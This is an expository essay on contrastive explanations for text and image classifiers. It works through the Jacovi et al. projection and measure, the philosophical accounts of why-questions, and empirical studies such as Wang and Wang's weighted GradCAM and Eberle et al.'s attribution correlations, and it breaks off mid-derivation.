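Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so the model gives the fact a higher probability than the foil exactly when *u* · *h* is positive. The weights of the other classes do not affect this comparison.

The philosopher of science Elliott Sober similarly argues that a probabilistic hypothesis cannot explain why one thing happened rather than another unless it gives the first a higher probability. A classifier that always outputs its highest-scoring class meets this requirement for every foil, apart from ties. A language model that picks its next word at random, in proportion to the probabilities, may not, because it can produce a word whose *u* · *h* against some foil is negative. Lewis is stricter and holds that nothing explains why a chance process had one outcome rather than another, whatever their probabilities, because the same history would have led up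 to either outcome. On this view, one can still explain why the model gave one word a higher probability than another, but not why it drew one rather than the other.

The contrastive direction also identifies the information in *h* that doesn't matter for the choice. Take any direction *v* at right angles to *u*, so that *v* · *u* = 0. Then

*v* · *w*_fact = *v* · *w*_foil

Moving the representation along *v* therefore changes both logits by the same amount. In a representation with 1,024 numbers, 1,023 independent directions have this property, and only one affects the choice between the two outputs.

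Jacovi and colleagues remove all the irrelevant directions at once. Their contrastive projection keeps only the part of *h* that lies along *u*:

*h*′ = (*uu*ᵀ / *u*ᵀ*u*) *h*

Here *u*ᵀ is *u* written as a row, so *uu*ᵀ is a matrix and *u*ᵀ*u* is a single number, the squared length of *u*. Multiplying both sides by *u*ᵀ gives *u*ᵀ*h*′ = *u*ᵀ*h*, so the logit difference stays the same. The operation is the opposite of an INLP step, since it keeps the part of *h* along one direction and removes the rest.

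For example, suppose a classifier represents a biography with two numbers. The first measures how medical the biography sounds, and the second measures how strongly it suggests that the person runs a small practice. Both are 1, so *h* = (1, 1). The weights are (2, 1) for "dentist", (2, 0) for "surgeon" and (0, 1) for "accountant". Dentists work in medicine, as surgeons do, and tend to run small practices, as accountants do.

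The logits are 3, 2 and 1, and softmax gives "dentist" a probability of 0.665. With "surgeon" as the foil, the contrastive direction is

*u* = (2, 1) − (2, 0) = (0, 1)

The projection keeps the second number and sets the first to zero, so *h*′ = (0, 1). The new logits are 1, 0 and 1.

"Dentist" still leads "surgeon" by 1, and its share of their combined probability is still 0.731. But its overall probability has fallen to 0.422, the same as that of "accountant", because the projection removed everything medical from the representation, which was what had separated "dentist" from "accountant".

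With "accountant" as the foil, *u* = (2, 0), and the projection keeps the medical part instead. The logits become 2, 2 and 0, so "dentist" still leads "accountant" by 2 but now ties with "surgeon". A representation can therefore contain everything relevant to one comparison and still lack what the model needed to reach its prediction.

Discarding the irrelevant directions preserves the difference between the logits of the fact and the foil, but it can change the logits themselves. In the example with "surgeon" as the foil, both fall by 2. This contradicts the original paper, where Jacovi and colleagues write that one can discard these directions without influencing the two logits.

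### Measuring a factor's part in the choice

The projection shows which part of the representation bears on a choice, but not which words or concepts put it there. For that, Jacovi and colleagues intervene on a factor and compare the model's probabilities before and after. If *p* stands for the probabilities before the intervention and *q* for those afterwards, their contrastive measure is

δ = *p*_fact / (*p*_fact + *p*_foil) − *q*_fact / (*q*_fact + *q*_foil)

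Each fraction is the fact's share of the combined probability of the fact and foil. The measure lies between −1 and 1. A positive value means that the model had been using the masked words as evidence for the fact and against the foil. A negative value means that the words had favoured the foil, and zero means that they made no difference to the choice between fact and foil.

The other classes drop out of each fraction. Every softmax probability has the same denominator, so it cancels, and the share becomes

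*p*_fact / (*p*_fact + *p*_foil) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*u* · *h*))

The share depends only on the logit difference. The projection preserves that difference, so it leaves the share unchanged too, which raises the question of what the projection adds to the measure.

A hypothetical new biography contains the words "medical center", "oral" and "braces", and the model gives it logits of 4 for "dentist", 3 for "surgeon" and 1 for "accountant". The table below shows how masking each term changes the logits, how much the probability of "dentist" falls as a result (the causal effect on the fact), and the contrastive measure against each foil.

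| Input | Dentist | Surgeon | Accountant | Causal effect on "dentist" | Measure against "surgeon" | Measure against "accountant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full biography | 4 | 3 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Without "medical center" | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.129 | 0 | 0.222 |
| Without "oral" | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.493 | 0.462 | 0.453 |
| Without "braces" | 3.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.113 | 0.109 | 0.028 |

Masking "medical center" lowers the logits of both medical occupations by 2. The probability of "dentist" falls from 0.705 to 0.576, but its logit lead over "surgeon" stays at 1, so the measure is exactly zero. Against "accountant", the lead shrinks from 3 to 1, and the share of the pair's combined probability that goes to "dentist" falls from about 95 per cent to 73 per cent.

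"Oral" has the largest effect on every measure. Without it, the model would have output "surgeon".

Causal and contrastive explanations can rank "medical center" and "braces" differently. "Medical center" has the slightly larger causal effect on "dentist", but with "surgeon" as the foil, "braces" matters and "medical center" doesn't. With "accountant" as the foil, "medical center" matters about eight times as much as "braces". The logits are invented, so they show only that the order of two factors can change with the question, not how often this happens in trained models.

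### Ranking factors and ranking foils

Jacovi and colleagues use the measure in two ways. The first is to hold the foil fixed and rank the factors by how much they made the model choose "dentist" rather than "surgeon". In the example, "oral" ranks first and "braces" second, while "medical center" contributes nothing. This use suits someone investigating a mistake who already knows the correct label, since that label can serve as the foil.

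They can also hold the factor fixed and rank the foils by how much the factor helped to rule them out. "Medical center", for example, helped to rule out "accountant" but not "surgeon". The user doesn't need to have an alternative in mind. A developer who suspects that a model relies on people's names can go through every other occupation and see which decisions the names affect most.

The ranking of foils depends partly on the scale. Masking "oral" reduces the lead of "dentist" over "accountant" by 3 and over "surgeon" by 2, so the change in logit difference ranks "accountant" first. The contrastive measure ranks "surgeon" first, by 0.462 to 0.453, because shares of probability change fastest when two outputs are nearly level and hardly at all when one is far ahead. "Dentist" started so far ahead of "accountant" that part of the drop barely changed its share. Both figures are correct, but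 the contrastive measure gives more weight to foils that were close to winning.

Erasing a concept such as gender from a representation removes it for women and men alike, and Jacovi and colleagues do not interpret the sign of the resulting measure as they do for masked words. To find out which way gender pushes the model, they also compare the direction that encodes gender in the representation with the contrastive direction *u*. If the direction for "male" points broadly the same way as *u*, signs that the person is a man push the model toward the fact, and if it points the opposite way, they push it toward the foil.

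Both uses compare the fact with a single alternative. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that future work could compare it with several alternatives at once by projecting onto a larger subspace instead of one direction.

### A factor that changes the choice but not the probability

In the table, every factor with a positive contrastive measure also raised the probability of "dentist", but this need not be so. Suppose the biography contains the phrase "runs a small practice" and the logits are 4 for "dentist", 3 for "surgeon" and 3 for "accountant". Masking the phrase leaves the logit for "dentist" at 4, raises "surgeon" to 3.6 and lowers "accountant" to 1.27.

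Removing the phrase leaves the probability of "dentist" at 0.576, because "surgeon" gains what "accountant" loses. But the contrastive measure is 0.132 against "surgeon" and −0.208 against "accountant". The phrase had widened the lead of "dentist" over "surgeon" and narrowed its lead over "accountant".

The phrase had no causal effect on the fact. An analyst who asked contrastive questions only about factors with such an effect would therefore miss it. Feder and colleagues' sum over all the classes would detect it, with a value of about 0.35, but wouldn't show which foil the phrase had favoured.

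van Fraassen had allowed for something similar in 1980. He held that a good answer to a why-question favours the topic over its rivals, and that it can do so while making the topic itself less likely. In his example there are 1,000 possible outcomes. Ten of them, including the one that happened, start with a probability of 0.099 each. After the answer, the one that happened has a probability of 0.090 and all the others have about 0.00001. It is less likely than before, but it now stands far above every rival.

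(The second set of probabilities adds up to only 0.1, which can't be right if the first set covered every possibility. Spreading the missing probability evenly over the other 999 outcomes would give each about 0.0009. The one that happened would then still be about 100 times as likely as any other, where before it had been level with nine of them.)

Under Lipton's difference condition, "runs a small practice" doesn't seem to explain why the output was "dentist" rather than "surgeon". The condition requires a cause of the fact, and the phrase leaves the probability of "dentist" unchanged. It explains why "surgeon" didn't score higher, but that meets only half of the condition. The contrastive measure still counts the phrase, because it would give the same value whether the phrase raised the score for "dentist" or lowered the score for "surgeon" by the same amount.

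The framework of Jacovi and colleagues contains both ideas. They first apply a causal test that is close to Lipton's requirement, but they define it by the change in the model's behaviour, without limiting it to the fact's probability. If the test counts changes in any class, "runs a small practice" passes and receives its score of 0.132, but if it counts only changes in "dentist", the phrase is excluded before the comparison with "surgeon".

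## The view that contrast is only a choice of what to measure

Some philosophers deny that contrastive questions need a special kind of answer. Dennis Temple, in *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (1988), argues that the contrastive and ordinary readings of a why-question are equivalent. On this proposal, as described in Gijsbers's *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (2017), "Why P rather than Q?" means "Why P and not Q?", and one answers it by explaining P and explaining not-Q.

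For a classifier, this makes the foil redundant. The model outputs one label per biography, so whenever it outputs "dentist" it doesn't output "surgeon". Shan notes that if P and Q exclude each other, "P and not Q" is logically equivalent to P. An explanation of "dentist" would then also explain "dentist rather than surgeon" and "dentist rather than accountant".

### Lipton's reply

Lipton objects that a contrast can be easier to explain than the fact alone. In an example that Gijsbers quotes, Lipton went to see the play *Jumpers* on an evening when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it may not explain why he saw *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out. On Temple's analysis, he would have to explain fully both why he went to *Jumpers* and why he didn't go to *Candide*, although answering the contrastive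 question requires less than either explanation.

The philosopher John Carroll replied that the preference does explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers*. Gijsbers finds this implausible. He imagines someone who repeatedly sticks a knife into his own hand and gives as his reason that putting the hand in a fire would hurt more. That may explain why he chose the knife over the fire, but it hardly explains why he is stabbing himself. Similarly, the word "oral" in a biography might explain why a model predicted "dentist" rather than "surgeon" without explaining why it predicted a medical occupation at all.

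Temple's analysis also has trouble when the foil changes. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude, where he runs particularly well. Lipton points out that the altitude explains why Johnson won rather than Christie, who has no such advantage, but not why he won rather than Williams, who is also a high-altitude specialist. Only one runner could win, so "Johnson and not Christie" and "Johnson and not Williams" both reduce to "Johnson won". If the questions meant no more than that, they would have the same answer.

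### The fact, given the fact or the foil

Hitchcock's *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism* (1999) offers a better reduction. As Gijsbers explains it, to explain why P rather than Q is to explain P while assuming that either P or Q happened. This avoids Lipton's first objection, because once we assume that he went to one of the two plays, his taste for contemporary drama may be enough to explain which one he chose. The answer can also change with the foil, because a different foil means a different assumption.

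In Hitchcock's theory, a factor helps to explain P if it changes the probability of P, given what we already know. To explain why P rather than Q, we add "P or Q" to what we know. The probability that the label is "dentist", given that it is either "dentist" or "surgeon", is the share that Jacovi and colleagues use in their contrastive measure. Their measure is therefore a version of Hitchcock's test in which the researcher changes the text and runs the model again. Hitchcock also argues from his account, against Lewis, that if we can explain the outcome of a chance process at all, we can explain why it had that outcome rather than another.

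Shan doubts that this reduction removes the contrast, because the foil remains as a presupposition. Someone who thinks all explanations are contrastive could accept the analysis without changing their view. Gijsbers is more conciliatory and regards contrastive explanations as fragments of one full explanation, which would cover every way the event could have failed to happen. Nobody can give such an explanation of an everyday event, but a classifier with five occupations has only four foils for each prediction. The fact's four logit leads over those foils determine the probabilities of all five classes.

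### What the projection adds

In the published method for text classifiers, the projection onto the contrastive direction *u* and the measure that compares the fact with the foil could each make the method contrastive. The formulas imply that only the measure affects the scores.

Jacovi and colleagues remove a factor first and project afterwards. Let *h* be the original representation, *h*⁻ the representation after the removal, and *P* the projection. If σ is the sigmoid function, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)), the contrastive measure without the projection is

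δ = σ(*u* · *h*) − σ(*u* · *h*⁻)

The projection preserves the logit difference for any vector, so *u* · *Ph*⁻ = *u* · *h*⁻. With the projection, the measure is

σ(*u* · *h*) − σ(*u* · *Ph*⁻) = σ(*u* · *h*) − σ(*u* · *h*⁻) = δ

Projecting after the removal cannot change any score, so it cannot change any ranking of factors or foils. This follows from the published formulas, not from experiments, and it holds for every text and for both masked words and erased concepts. Projecting onto a larger space that contains the contrastive directions for several foils wouldn't change the scores either, because it would preserve the fact's lead over each foil.

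To check their method, Jacovi and colleagues inserted artificial tokens, which they call "stains", into training texts to distinguish particular labels, and trained a model on those texts. The method correctly ranked the stains as the most contrastive highlights and the corresponding labels as the most contrastive foils. This supports the measure, but by the derivation, the ranking would have been the same without the projection.

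The projection changes the probabilities of the other classes, which is how "dentist" ended up level with "accountant" in the earlier example with two numbers per biography. The new logit for "accountant" depends on how its weights align with the contrastive direction, an alignment that has nothing to do with the comparison between dentists and surgeons. If a researcher applied the projection and then measured the causal effect on "dentist", the result would partly reflect this alignment.

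The order of the two steps also matters. Suppose a researcher projects first and then erases a concept with a projection *N*, such as the one that INLP produces. The logit difference becomes

*u* · *NPh* = (*u* · *Nu* / *u* · *u*)(*u* · *h*)

The first bracket lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the class weights and the erased directions, so every text with the same initial lead gets the same score, however strongly it expresses the concept. If *N* removes a single direction at an angle θ to *u*, the bracket equals sin²θ.

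For example, take *u* = (0, 1) again, and suppose a concept lies along the direction (1, 1). The sum of a representation's two numbers then indicates how strongly the text expresses the concept, and a negative sum means the text expresses the opposite. In all three texts below, "dentist" starts with a lead of 1 over "surgeon".

| Representation | Strength of concept | Lead after erasing | Measure | Lead after projecting, then erasing | Measure |
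|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0.231 | 0.5 | 0.109 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.109 |
| (−3, 1) | −2 | 2 | −0.150 | 0.5 | 0.109 |

Erasing first gives sensible results. The concept helped "dentist" in the first text, was absent from the second, and helped "surgeon" in the third, which expressed its opposite. Projecting first gives all three texts the same positive score, including the one without the concept. Jacovi and colleagues chose the right order, but it makes the projection unnecessary for their measure.

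### The rivals inside an ordinary probability

The derivation supports the view that contrast is a choice of measure. But further algebra shows that even the usual measure without a foil contains a comparison, which complicates that view.

Many explanation methods use gradients instead of removing factors. A gradient shows how fast an output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. For an output *t*, softmax gives

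log *p*ₜ = *z*ₜ − log Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ)

Taking the gradient of both sides gives

∇log *p*ₜ = ∇*z*ₜ − Σₖ *p*ₖ∇*z*ₖ = Σₖ *p*ₖ∇(*z*ₜ − *z*ₖ)

The last step works because the probabilities add up to one. The result is a sum of the contrasts between *t* and every class, each weighted by that class's probability. (The contrast of *t* with itself is zero.) An explanation of a probability therefore has an implicit foil, a mixture of all the other classes in which the most likely ones have the most weight.

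Suppose a model gives "dentist" a probability of 0.7, "surgeon" 0.2 and "accountant" 0.1. One phrase raises the logits of "dentist" and "surgeon" by the same small amount, while another raises only the logit of "dentist". The table gives each phrase's score per unit of change under four measures.

| Logits that the phrase raises | Logit of "dentist" | Log probability of "dentist" | "Dentist" against "surgeon" | "Dentist" against "accountant" |
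|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dentist" and "surgeon" | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Dentist" only | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |

The two phrases score the same on the logit of "dentist" but differently on its probability, because "surgeon" is the main rival. Measured by probability, the first phrase's score is already much of the way to zero, which is its score when "surgeon" is the named foil.

With only two classes, as in a sentiment classifier that labels text positive or negative, "Why positive?" and "Why positive rather than negative?" have the same answer. The sum has a single term, the contrast between the fact and the other class, so the ordinary and contrastive explanations rank every factor in the same order. If the researcher masks words instead, the two measures are equal. The probabilities of the fact and the foil add up to 1, so each denominator in the contrastive measure is 1 and the measure reduces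 to the causal effect on the fact.

On the causal view, the analyst doesn't have to name a foil, but measuring the fact's probability still compares the fact with its rivals, each weighted by the model's own probabilities. Philosophers have argued about a similar case. Gijsbers quotes David-Hillel Ruben, who called "explaining why *e* occurred rather than not" a tedious pleonasm for explaining why *e* occurred. For a classifier, "not dentist" is a more specific foil than it seems. In the example, it consists of "surgeon" and "accountant", with "surgeon" given twice the weight.

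### Explaining a logit or a probability

In *Why Not Other Classes?*, Wang and Wang (2022) based an explanation method for image classifiers on this algebra. They start with an explanation of the fact's logit and subtract the explanations of the other logits, each weighted by its class's share of the probability not assigned to the fact. They call the result a weighted contrast. With the probabilities above, the weights are two thirds for "surgeon" and one third for "accountant".

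They prove that for gradient methods this is equivalent to explaining the fact's softmax probability, apart from a scaling factor that is the same for every part of the input. One can therefore start the calculation from the probability instead of the logit, without computing an explanation for each class.

Wang and Wang also give a reason to distrust explanations of a single logit. In a linear model, adding the same amount to one feature's weight for every class changes all the logits equally, so the probabilities and predictions stay the same. But it changes the feature's score for any given class, and that score can be made to take any value by choosing the amount added. A score that compares classes does not have this problem.

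This matters in practice because classifiers written in PyTorch, a common programming library, usually output logits without applying softmax. Wang and Wang found that popular explanation tools often explained the logit, even when using methods designed for the probability. Two researchers could both say they had explained "dentist" without a foil, but only the one who explained the probability would have compared it with the other occupations.

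They tested the difference on photographs with GradCAM, which produces a heatmap of the regions that count for or against a class. For one picture, a classifier gave "northern fulmar" a probability of 0.731 and "black-footed albatross" 0.221. Ordinary GradCAM produced similar heatmaps for the two seabirds, since both logits depended on the same parts of the bird. Blurring the regions that supposedly counted against the albatross should have made that label more likely, but its probability fell below 0.05. When they used the weighted contrast to choose which regions to blur, the albatross probability rose to 0.835.

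Wang and Wang ran a larger test on five image collections of similar-looking things, including birds, aircraft and food. They kept only the regions that counted for a class, or only those that counted against it, and obscured the rest. They then measured the class's probability as a share of the combined probability of the two most likely classes. They used only images whose second most likely class had a probability above 0.1.

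Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the test on the bird pictures with their own code. They also obscured the same number of pixels for both methods, so that neither could benefit from marking a larger area. The table gives the average shares for GradCAM when they blurred the unwanted regions.

| Class and study | Original picture | Regions for, ordinary | Regions for, weighted | Regions against, ordinary | Regions against, weighted |
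|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest, Wang and Wang | 0.710 | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.440 | 0.248 |
| Likeliest, Eriksson and colleagues | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second, Wang and Wang | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
| Second, Eriksson and colleagues | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The weighted contrast did better in every comparison. The ordinary heatmap for the second class was misleading, because keeping only the regions it marked as evidence against that class raised the class's share from about 0.29 to more than 0.4 in both studies.

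Wang and Wang also tested nine image networks on 50,000 pictures from 1,000 classes. They changed each pixel by a tiny amount in the direction that an explanation marked as favourable to the target class. Pixel changes based on the weighted contrast raised the class's probability and the model's accuracy most. Changes in the logit did not match the changes in probability or accuracy. Eriksson and colleagues found the same pattern, but only after correcting an equation and learning from Wang and Wang that the limit on the pixel changes had been 0.003, not the published 0.001. They couldn't reproduce the look of the heatmaps, and their versions had much larger negative areas.

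The results reproduce well, but they are weaker evidence for contrast than they appear. Eriksson and colleagues point out that all the tests judge explanations by class probability, so it "seems obvious" that a method that starts from the probability will beat one that starts from the logit. In the experiment with tiny changes, this is almost true by definition, because the gradient of the probability points in the direction that raises it fastest. The blurring test has the same weakness, since the share of the top two classes depends on the difference between their logits. Both tests show that an explanation of one quantity can be a poor guide to another, but not that people should care more about probabilities than about logits.

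Wang and Wang don't claim that explaining either the logit or the probability is always better. In their experiments, explanations of the logit were better at locating the object in the picture, while explanations of the probability concentrated on what distinguished the classes. They conclude that the choice should depend on the explanation's purpose, which is close to saying that contrast is a choice of what to measure. Eriksson and colleagues note that researchers already commonly started from the probability and that the original GradCAM paper mentions this option. They therefore see the main value of the work as explaining what the choice does.

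The choice also matters less when the model is confident. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the blurring test on pictures in which the second class had a probability below 0.1. The most likely class started with an average probability of 0.985. Keeping only the regions in its favour left it at 0.981 with the ordinary heatmap and 0.979 with the weighted one. Keeping only the regions against it still gave different results, 0.442 and 0.351 respectively. When one class dominated completely, the two kinds of heatmap looked the same.

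### The foil still has to be chosen

The reductive view is right about the calculations, since the same scoring method works for a logit difference, a probability or a share of two probabilities. But someone has to choose which of these to use, and the choice affects which factors matter.

Even methods that choose the foil automatically can disagree. Besides their own weighted contrast, Wang and Wang tested a "max contrast", which compares the fact only with its strongest rival, and a "mean contrast", which gives all rivals equal weight. With 200 kinds of bird, the mean contrast gave each rival a weight of only 1/199. Positive and negative scores largely cancelled, and the heatmap looked almost the same as one with no contrast. The max contrast produced heatmaps for the two likeliest classes that were exact inverses of each other, and gave no information about the third. In one picture, only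 the weighted contrast showed that the bird's head counted towards both the first class, "groove-billed ani", and the third, "shiny cowbird", but more towards the cowbird.

Weighting the rivals by probability is a reasonable default for someone who wants to know what the model nearly predicted instead. It is a poor choice for someone interested in an output to which the model gave a low probability. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels a surgeon's biography, giving "dentist" 0.7, "accountant" 0.299 and "surgeon" 0.001. An explanation of the probability of "dentist" then gives "accountant" more than 99 per cent of the weight in the comparison. The phrase "medical center" in the biography will probably score highly, because it favours "dentist" over "accountant". But the developer, who knows the correct label, needs to know why the model ranked "dentist" above "surgeon", and the phrase may contribute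 nothing to that comparison. Eriksson and colleagues also suggest comparing a wrong prediction with the correct class, which they think can help even when the model was confident.

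## Do the rankings of factors and foils differ in trained text classifiers?

The tables in the earlier sections used invented logits, so they show that a foil can reorder the factors but not how often it does. Jacovi and colleagues applied their method to trained classifiers for two tasks, natural language inference and predicting occupations from biographies. They tested whether contrastive explanations can reveal bias but, as Eberle and colleagues point out, not the quality of the explanations. Two years later, Eberle and colleagues scored the words of whole test sets with and without a foil, in nine models, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed.

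### Planted words

Nobody knows the correct ranking of factors for an ordinary classifier, so a method's ranking can't be checked against it. Data staining addresses this by adding a factor whose role the researcher knows. The researcher puts a particular word at the start of the training texts that belong to one class. This prefix is unrelated to the content but reveals the label, so a model trained on these texts will almost certainly learn to use it. An explanation method that works should then identify the prefix.

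The contrastive measure of Jacovi and colleagues picked out the words they had planted. But masking a word that reveals the label should also greatly lower the fact's probability, so a causal explanation without a foil would probably find the word too.

Planted words are more useful for testing how a method ranks foils. Suppose a task has three labels, A, B and C, and "blue" opens every text labelled A while "green" opens all the others. In a text labelled B, the word "green" rules out A but doesn't help the model choose between B and C. A method that ranks foils should therefore rank A first and score C near zero. The contrastive measure passed this kind of check as well.

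The causal effect on the fact cannot produce such a ranking, because it is a single number that does not depend on a foil. But a researcher who masked "green" and recorded the new probability of every class would see A's probability rise and those of B and C fall, and could work out the same ranking. In this case, contrast makes the ranking easier to read and requires no new experiment.

### Word overlap and negation

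In natural language inference, a classifier can use word overlap as a shortcut. It can get many examples right by answering "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first) whenever the second sentence repeats the first one's words. For example, "A dog is chasing a ball" follows from "A dog is chasing a ball in the park" and adds no new words.

In a foil-free explanation of such a classifier, overlap would count towards entailment. How useful overlap is as evidence should depend on whether the alternative is "contradiction" or "neutral", the label for sentences that neither follow from the premise nor conflict with it.

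A neutral sentence usually adds something new, such as the dog's owner, so a lack of new words is evidence against "neutral". A contradictory sentence can reuse nearly every word and add "not". Overlap should therefore have a higher contrastive score against "neutral" than against "contradiction". If a model's scores had this pattern, someone trying to fix the shortcut would know to look for neutral pairs labelled as entailment.

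The pattern could also come from the scale of the measure, which gives little weight to foils that are far behind. Suppose "entailment" has a logit lead of 1 over "neutral" and 6 over "contradiction", and removing overlap reduces both leads by 2. The share falls by 0.462 against "neutral" but by only 0.016 against "contradiction", although the change in the logits is the same. The scores do show where overlap can change the choice between two labels, but a researcher would need the changes in logit difference to tell whether overlap is evidence against only one of the labels.

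Negation is another possible shortcut, since people often use words like "not" or "never" to write a contradictory sentence. Erasing negation from the representation *h* may not show whether a model uses it, because the encoder may already have used "not" to detect that two sentences conflict. Masking avoids this problem because the word never enters the network.

A third shortcut involves the whole second sentence, called the hypothesis. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses to fit assigned labels in both SNLI and MultiNLI, the two standard datasets for this task, and their word choices often let a model predict the label without seeing the first sentence. These word choices may differ between the two datasets, so a developer can't assume that the ranking of foils for a model trained on one dataset will hold for another model doing the same task.

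### Gender in biographies

The biographies come from BIOS, a dataset that Eberle and colleagues also used. It lists each person's occupation and gender, so researchers can study whether a classifier relies on gender. Some occupations share most of their vocabulary. For example, paralegals and attorneys both work in law firms and deal with cases, courts and clients. Legal words help to distinguish either profession from "dentist" but do little to distinguish them from each other, so other information, such as gender, can matter more.

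The measured effect of gender on such a choice depends on the intervention. A biography with masked names and pronouns may still mention a women's college or a husband, so masking probably misses part of the effect. Erasing gender with INLP is more likely to overstate the effect, as it did in tests by Feder and colleagues. The true effect may well lie between the two results.

A foil can also reveal evidence that counted against the output. If masking names and pronouns gives a negative value for "physician" against "nurse", those words favoured "nurse", and the model predicted "physician" despite them. An explanation that listed only the reasons for the output would omit this, though a patient or an employer might want to know that the model used pronouns at all.

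### Why the sign means less after erasure

The sign of the measure is interpretable for masked words because masking removes particular words from a particular text. If removing "she" makes the fact less likely relative to the foil, then "she" supported the fact over the foil.

Erasure instead moves every biography to the same point along the direction that encodes gender, and the sign of the measure depends on where that point lies. Suppose men's biographies have a value of 3 along this direction and women's a value of 1, and each unit adds 0.5 to the fact's lead over the foil. An INLP step sets the value to zero for every biography. The lead falls by 1.5 for men and 0.5 for women, so the measure is positive for both, as though gender had helped the fact in every biography. But before erasure, gender made the lead smaller in women's biographies than in men's.

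If the eraser moved everyone to the average value of 2 instead, the lead would fall by 0.5 for men and rise by 0.5 for women. The signs would show which way gender had pushed each biography relative to the average. But with equal numbers of women and men, the mean change in the lead would be zero, and a researcher who looked only at the mean would conclude that gender made no difference. The size of a change after erasure can indicate that the model uses gender, but researchers have to determine the direction of its effect another way, such as by comparing the gender direction with the contrastive direction *u*.

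### Projecting without removing a factor

The contrastive projection does not change the contrastive measure, but researchers can also use it in a separate test. They leave every factor in place, project *h* onto the contrastive direction for one fact and one foil, and compare the model's probabilities before and after the projection.

One way to score the change is with a symmetrised KL divergence. KL divergence is a standard way to measure how far one set of probabilities is from another, but its value depends on which set comes first. Adding the two versions together removes that dependence. If *p* holds the original probabilities and *q* the new ones, the sum is

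*D* = Σₖ (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ) log(*p*ₖ / *q*ₖ)

A large divergence means that the projection removed much of what the model was using, so the foils with the smallest divergence are the ones whose comparison with the fact best accounts for the original output. The contrastive measure is read the other way, since a large value means that a factor mattered for the choice.

In the earlier example with two numbers per biography, the model gave "dentist" a probability of 0.665, "surgeon" 0.245 and "accountant" 0.090. The table shows the probabilities after projection.

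| Foil used for the projection | Dentist | Surgeon | Accountant | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 0.422 | 0.155 | 0.422 | 0.665 |
| Accountant | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.063 | 0.224 |

By this test, "accountant" is the better foil. The medical part of the representation separates dentists from accountants, and keeping it preserves more of the original output than keeping the part about small practices.

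But more than three quarters of the divergence for "surgeon" comes from the rise of "accountant", which is neither the fact nor the foil in that comparison. A classifier with 20 occupations has 18 such others for every pair, and their new probabilities depend on how their weights happen to line up with *u*. The test is therefore a reasonable measure of how much of a whole prediction one comparison can account for, but a poor guide to which foil a user should care about, since the strongest rival can come last, as "surgeon" does here. It also doesn't involve a factor, so it can rank foils but can't show which words or concepts separated them.

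### Scoring every word both ways

Eberle and colleagues tested how much naming a foil changes the ranking of words. They trained RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 language models in three sizes each. One task was to identify which of five medical occupations a biography described, and another was to sort Wikipedia abstracts about animals into eight groups, such as birds, insects and reptiles. Each dataset had 8,000 texts for training and 1,000 for testing. They also used two datasets of sentences with positive or negative sentiment.

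They scored each word by tracing an output back through the network rather than by masking words. Their methods included Gradient × Input, which multiplies a word's vector by the gradient of the output, and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the parts of each layer in turn until it reaches the words. They traced the logit of the predicted label for the foil-free scores and the logit difference for the contrastive scores.

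The table gives the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means that both methods rank the words identically, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

| Dataset and model size | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations, small | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Occupations, base | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Occupations, large | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Animals, small | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
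| Animals, base | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Animals, large | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

For RoBERTa, the kind of model that Jacovi and colleagues studied, the foil has little effect on the overall ranking of the words. It has more effect for GPT-2 and much more for T5. On the sentiment datasets, the correlation was above 0.99.

Eberle and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of explanation do not differ much in themselves. One possible reason is that a word like "dental" is strong evidence for "dentist" against all four other occupations, so it will rank near the top whichever foil the researcher picks. In the sample they inspected, every dentist's biography contained specialised words such as "dental", and every surgeon's contained words such as "surgery". By contrast, only half of the physicians' biographies contained even the general words "medical" or "medicine". RoBERTa-large was weakest on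 this class, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.80, compared with 0.98 for dentists.

The correlation can also be high when the order changes at the top of the list, which is the part people read. In a biography of 60 words, reversing the order of the five highest-scoring words and leaving the other 55 in place would still give a correlation of 0.999. Eberle and colleagues show a nurse's biography in which RoBERTa-large's most important word was "worked" without a foil and "abortion" with one. (The foil is "surgeon" in their text but "psychologist" in the caption.) They picked this example by hand, so it shows only that such changes occur in a model whose average correlation is 0.93.

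The two rankings agreed more when the model was more certain of its prediction. For RoBERTa with LRP, the correlation between certainty and agreement was between 0.6 and 0.73. Eriksson and colleagues saw something similar in image classifiers, where the heatmaps looked the same once one class dominated. A test set on which the model is mostly confident will therefore make the foil seem less important than it is in doubtful cases, where someone is most likely to ask why the model didn't choose the other label.

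Eberle and colleagues also counted gendered words among the five highest-scoring words in each text. They found the most for "nurse" and "surgeon", the two occupations with the most uneven gender balance. GPT-2 relied on such words more than the other models did, especially according to LRP. But these counts don't show which alternative the words helped to rule out.

### How much agreement to expect

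The correlations are hard to judge without knowing how large they would be if the evidence for the fact and the evidence for the foil were unrelated. Let *a* be a word's score for the fact and *b* its score for the foil. With Gradient × Input, the contrastive score is exactly *a* − *b* and the foil-free score is *a*. Because both include *a*, they will correlate even if *a* and *b* are unrelated.

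If *a* and *b* vary by the same amount from word to word and have a correlation of ρ, the correlation between *a* and *a* − *b* is

*r* = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

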